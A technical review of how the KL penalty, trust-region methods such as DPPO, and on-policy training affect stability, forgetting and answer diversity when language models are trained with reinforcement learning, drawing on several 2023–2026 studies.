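Long tasks create a mismatch between the policy being updated and the one that generated its training texts, which the KL penalty toward the starting model does not address. Large systems often update the policy on texts from an earlier version, which in Ivison and colleagues' setup could be up to four steps behind. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training programs round numbers differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

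These differences accumulate. If the two programs' log probabilities differ by a random 0.01 nats per token, the total is typically off by 0.17 nats over 300 tokens, or about 19% in probability. Over 20,000 tokens it is off by 1.4 nats, a factor of four. When a model uses tools, one changed command also leads to different output, which changes the situation for everything that follows. Lambert reports that the instabilities in the terminal experiments did not appear when tasks took fewer than five rounds and grew once they took more than ten. He concludes that the most important failure had become drift from the sampling model rather than from the starting model.

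PPO's clipping already limits the difference between the sampling model and the updated one, but it uses the ratio of their probabilities, which is a poor measure of change for rare tokens. If the sampling model gives a token a probability of 0.00010 and the updated model gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3, and clipping can exclude the token although its probability has changed by only 0.00003. For common tokens, clipping allows much larger shifts.

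Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which limits the amount of probability that moves. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Computing this at every position would require both programs' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A cheaper version treats each choice as having only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The distance is then

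|π(token) − μ(token)|

where μ is the sampling model. If this distance exceeds a threshold δ, and the update would push the two models further apart, DPPO drops the token from the update. A token whose update would bring them closer together still counts.

Ivison and colleagues used this version with δ = 0.1. The table compares it with PPO's clipping at ε = 0.2. Each entry is the probability at which a token stops contributing to the update.

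| Probability at sampling | Rising, PPO | Rising, DPPO | Falling, PPO | Falling, DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.008 | no limit |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | no limit | no limit | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The two rules agree for a token with probability 0.5. DPPO lets the probability of a rare token rise much further, and it stops the probability of a common token from falling as far. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that a limit on the ratio is too strict for rare tokens, which are often the ones with which a policy explores new approaches.

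Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained more efficiently and stably than GRPO. Ivison and colleagues also found it more stable in pilot runs, but their runs still often collapsed after 300 steps until they made other changes. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision reduced the disagreement between the two programs. Sampling 32 answers per task instead of 8, with the same total batch size, also helped. They were surprised that a more reliable system for running the commands could be enough to turn a collapse at step 300 into smooth training to step 1,000. Some of the instability therefore came from noise in the tasks, which neither DPPO nor a KL penalty removes.

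Lambert describes GLM-5's IcePop and the Kimi models' limits on the log ratio as serving the same purpose, since both drop tokens from the update when the two models' probabilities for them differ too much.

Like PPO's clipping, these methods limit drift from the sampling model but not the total distance from the starting model. With δ = 0.1, a token's probability can still rise from 0.01 to 0.91 in about nine batches. These methods can replace the penalty where its benefit was stability, but not where a developer relies on it to protect against a faulty reward or to preserve something that the reward does not measure.

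### A penalty that varies by domain

DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a run that uses both restraints. The stages after pretraining, which included thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. DeepSeek kept the KL penalty and added the importance weight missing from GRPO's estimator, the same correction Zhang and colleagues derived.

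According to DeepSeek, the uncorrected estimator's oversized updates for rarely sampled tokens accumulate, degrade the quality of later samples and destabilise training. Here a badly computed penalty made the text worse, whereas the usual worry is that text will get worse without a penalty.

DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. It presents this as practical experience, without figures, and does not say which domains need a strong penalty.

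The difference may be due to the rewards. DeepSeek trained reasoning, tool use and general assistance together in a single stage. Fixed rules checked the outcomes of reasoning and tool use, while a language model graded answers to general requests against criteria written for each prompt. Such grades are easier to exploit than a check of a math answer, so there is more for a penalty to prevent. Mixing the tasks may also help because a penalty on general prompts still compares the policy with the starting model on those prompts while training on math changes the parameters that both kinds of task share.

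DeepSeek combined the penalty with other measures to keep the reasoning readable. The reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks included a term for language consistency. DeepSeek also excluded very improbable tokens during sampling and applied the same exclusion when it computed the updates, which it says helped to preserve consistent language. Developers who know which quality they want to preserve can reward it directly instead of relying on the starting model to supply it.

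To limit drift from the sampling model, DeepSeek left a whole answer out of the policy update if it scored below its group's average and the policy had become much less likely to write it since sampling. Mistakes that the current policy still makes are useful to learn from, but lowering the probability of an answer it would no longer write can misdirect training. DeepSeek observed that leaving these answers out made some otherwise unstable runs stable.

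DeepSeek also had to address a problem specific to its mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Small numerical differences can send the same token to different subnetworks during sampling and training. DeepSeek recorded which subnetworks were used during sampling and used the same ones for the update, a step it called crucial for stability.

The V3.2 report thus shows that developers can use the older penalty and the newer limits together. Ai2's general training library also still has a penalty, with a default β of 0.05 according to Lambert. That default is weak evidence of what developers do in practice, however, since Ivison and colleagues overrode it when they extended the library for their terminal experiments.

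### Missing comparisons and closed laboratories

The successful runs without a penalty show that training a strong reasoning model does not require one, but not that removing it caused the success, because each recipe also changed many other things. Published reports are also biased toward successes, since a team whose unpenalised run collapsed would probably fix or abandon it and report only a recipe that worked.

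The scores in these reports mostly come from mathematics, programming and terminal tasks. A model could improve on all of these while its answers became less varied or its conversation got worse. The InstructGPT study included human ratings for a range of penalty coefficients, including zero. Lambert and Ivison and colleagues describe no comparable ratings in the reports on GLM-5, Kimi or the terminal agents.

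Developers of closed models reveal even less. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report both concealed key details of training. The team's first attempt with GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47%, and they took the gap as a sign that the R1 report had omitted something important. The evidence of a trend away from the penalty therefore comes from developers who publish their recipes, most of whom work with open models and automatically checked tasks.

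## Measurements of forgetting and diversity after training

Several groups have trained smaller models in different ways and tested them before and after on skills the training did not cover, looking for damage that might not show up in reports on large training runs. Researchers call the loss of such skills catastrophic forgetting. These studies mostly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and a few also compare runs with and without the KL penalty.

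### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

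A model can forget little because it learned little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping earlier skills. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on earlier skills hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lowered those scores, and in math even a small improvement on the new task came with a sharp drop in earlier skills.

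They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on the new task's prompts:

KL(π₀‖π) = E[log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π₀

This is the forward direction, the opposite of the one in the KL penalty. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

The search needed many complete training runs, so most of it used a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Any digit with the same parity as the one shown counted as correct, so both "4" and "8" were correct for an image of a 4. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing together, then on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A curve based on the forward KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²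 = 0.96). The reverse KL divergence gave an R² of 0.93, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved gave at most 0.58. For the language models, the forward KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71, a weaker fit that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

This correlation could arise because more aggressive training increases both drift and forgetting. Another experiment with the digits is better evidence of a causal link. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the least divergence from the starting network and used them for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Supervised training therefore need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning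 if its examples are close to what the model would already do.

### How learning from its own samples keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less probable, while supervised fine-tuning does neither. Either difference might explain the smaller drift, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately on the chemistry questions. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers but takes all its examples from other sources, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) explained the smaller drift.

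Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network starts by answering "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and some odd digit with probability 0.2. Several policies are then perfectly accurate, at very different distances from the start:

| Policy | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL(π‖π₀), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correct answers in their original proportions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
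| Always "4" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

On-policy training can reinforce only answers the network already gives, so it moves probability from the odd digits to "4" and "8". Supervised training moves the network toward whatever labels the dataset contains. If those labels are all "8", the network moves seven times as far as necessary.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. This policy is the second row in the example and the limit of the formula for π* as β approaches zero. In this idealised case, training without a penalty leads to the same policy as training with an extremely weak one.

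The proof treats training as a series of complete projections, first onto the correct answers and then onto what the network can represent, whereas a real program takes small gradient steps. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the first step raises the score of "4" three times as much as that of "8", because the network answers "4" three times as often. Further steps push the policy toward always answering "4". That policy is still much closer to the starting model than one that always answers "8", but it has lost one of its two correct answers. On-policy training can therefore both limit drift and reduce variety.

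### Runs with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition math and two sets of safety prompts. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task followed by the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

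| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised training on Countdown also reduced the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on chat prompts from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning, the win rate was 42.0%.

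Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance of gains and losses was similar except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. They concluded that the penalty does not explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The exception may matter because GRPO also caused the most forgetting for that combination in the table above, and a penalty can show little benefit in runs that barely damage other skills without it.

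The result seems to conflict with reverse KL's reputation for being mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak, or mode, of a distribution. That reputation would suggest that reinforcement learning, which works in the reverse direction, forgets more than supervised training.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows when that reasoning fails. The target had a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. A policy with a single bell curve had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. When its overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak in forward training and 0.70 in reverse training. A policy with two bell curves could keep one in place and move the other. It then lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak in forward training, while reverse training left that overlap largely intact.

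The difference comes from the source of the samples. In forward training they all came from the new task, so training moved probability away from the old peak to cover them. In reverse training they came from the policy, and those near the old peak already fitted the target, so there was little to correct. A language model with many skills presumably resembles the policy with two curves. However, when Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further away, reverse training began to forget too, so it may not protect old skills when the new task is very unlike anything the model already does.

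### Whether the penalty is redundant

Together, the two studies suggest that on-policy training already keeps a model close to its starting point, as the KL penalty is meant to do. However, both used automatically checked rewards, and on-policy training does not guarantee that a model keeps its skills. InstructGPT was also trained on its own samples, but against a reward model, and it lost reading and translation skills even with a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues restored those skills mainly by mixing in pretraining text.

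The runs were also short. Chen and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for V3.2 took thousands of steps on several kinds of task. Shenfeld and colleagues say that it is still unknown how their relation behaves in the largest models, and that they did not study methods that learn from samples from earlier policies, as many large training runs do.

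A third study did find that the penalty reduced forgetting. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on planning problems in random graphs, then trained it on other such problems with policy gradients. Without a penalty, the model learned the new problems better but kept forgetting ones from the supervised stage, while a strong penalty hindered learning.

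*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this harm to the penalty being too broad, since it also discourages the model from moving away from its wrong answers. The paper proposes a penalty that preserves only the proportions among correct answers. In theory, the harm depends heavily on the penalty coefficient β. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 1 point, the optimal policy is still wrong 35% of the time at β = 0.5, but only about eight times in a billion at β = 0.05. At such small coefficients, any harm must come mostly from the penalty's effect on training before the policy reaches the optimum.

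The KL divergence is also a less reliable predictor of forgetting than the digit experiment suggests. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. Qwen 1.5B trained by GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 34.9 nats and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. The same model, fine-tuned on its own correct MMLU answers, had a divergence of 3.0 nats but lost 14.0 points. The two may still be closely related within one task, since these figures come from different tasks with different answer lengths. But limiting the divergence measured on the new task's prompts would not reliably prevent forgetting across tasks.

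That second model also shows that training on examples close to the starting model is not always enough to prevent forgetting. It learned from the starting model's own correct answers, which are the closest possible target according to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting fell substantially when they generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data. A model can evidently move far from its starting point while fitting a fixed set of its own answers, and fresh samples help correct this.

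### Penalising drift directly

Even a perfect correlation between divergence and forgetting would not show that a KL penalty prevents forgetting, because a policy might reduce the measured divergence without preserving what the old skills depend on. One way to test this is to add the penalty to supervised training, which has no on-policy samples to keep the model close to the starting model.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by other models. They added a reverse KL penalty toward the starting model but found no setting that worked well. A weak penalty did not prevent forgetting, and a stronger one suppressed learning without preserving the earlier skills.

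Chavan and colleagues' own method restricts the weights instead, blocking changes along the 99% of directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly and leaving only the weakest free. After training on science questions, models with 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about one percentage point of their earlier scores, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 30 to 40 points for models of all sizes. The restriction also reduced the KL divergence from the starting model on general text by a factor of two to four. Low divergence and good retention occurred together, but the KL penalty was not an effective way to obtain them. Chavan and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own rewrites of the data. These models still forgot a great deal when the data contained long reasoning, so approximately on-policy data was not always enough to prevent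 forgetting.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a KL penalty much more useful. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty reduced forgetting substantially. Replay, which mixes in text resembling the original training data, reduced forgetting about threefold on its own. Combining replay with the penalty at β = 0.001 reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model learned the new task as well as in standard fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, data and trainable parameters, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

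### Accuracy when the task changes

Training can also make a skill so narrow that it fails when the instructions change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate city streets from text descriptions. The model gave directions by compass point, such as "northeast", during training, but had to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. The starting model chose the right action in 80.8% of test steps. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised this to 91.8%, while further supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model, with the same amount of computation, reduced it to 1.3%.

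The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The success rate on the test rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised training.

Chu and colleagues gave the starting model some supervised training before reinforcement learning. Without that training, reinforcement learning failed in the card game because the model wrote rambling answers that the program could not score. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore flexibility to a model that had already had too much supervised training.

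Later work attributes much of the supervised model's failure to its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the failure largely to training prompts that never varied, and reports that supervised fine-tuning with varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on its decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that supervised training could even generalise better than reinforcement learning if its examples came from a careful mixture of sources and both methods had the same budget for generating answers. Chu and colleagues' figures are therefore evidence about training on narrow examples more than about supervised training in general.

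### Variety among the answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the diversity of answers from 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained to summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and used three measures. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second represents each answer's meaning as a vector and computes the average dissimilarity between the vectors. The third uses a language model to classify whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another, and treats more contradictions as more diversity.

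By these measures, answers to the same prompt were substantially less diverse after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, which suggests that the model had acquired a uniform style. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data.

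Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05, as Stiennon and colleagues had, because it balanced performance and over-optimisation in their early experiments. At this standard strength, the penalty did not prevent a large loss of diversity, which fits the proofs that the penalised objective can have a low-diversity optimum.

The KL penalty can still preserve some variety in the model's outputs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Kirk and colleagues for the claim that the penalty strongly affects the balance between diversity and quality. In the paper's experiments, raising the penalty's coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than sampling with greater randomness during training did. The paper's method adds a reward for novelty, which increased diversity further at the same β without lowering the reward model's scores.

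*SuperHF* (2023) gives the clearest comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. It replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training guided by a reward model. Two LLaMA runs differed only in the penalty. Without it, the model earned the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower, and the answers stayed almost as varied as the starting model's. This is good evidence that a penalty can preserve variety under a learned reward, although the coefficient is not directly comparable with those used in PPO or GRPO.

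A penalty may also seem to preserve diversity on one measure but not on another. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished texts, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues' policy with an entropy bonus chose quite random tokens but produced similar texts.
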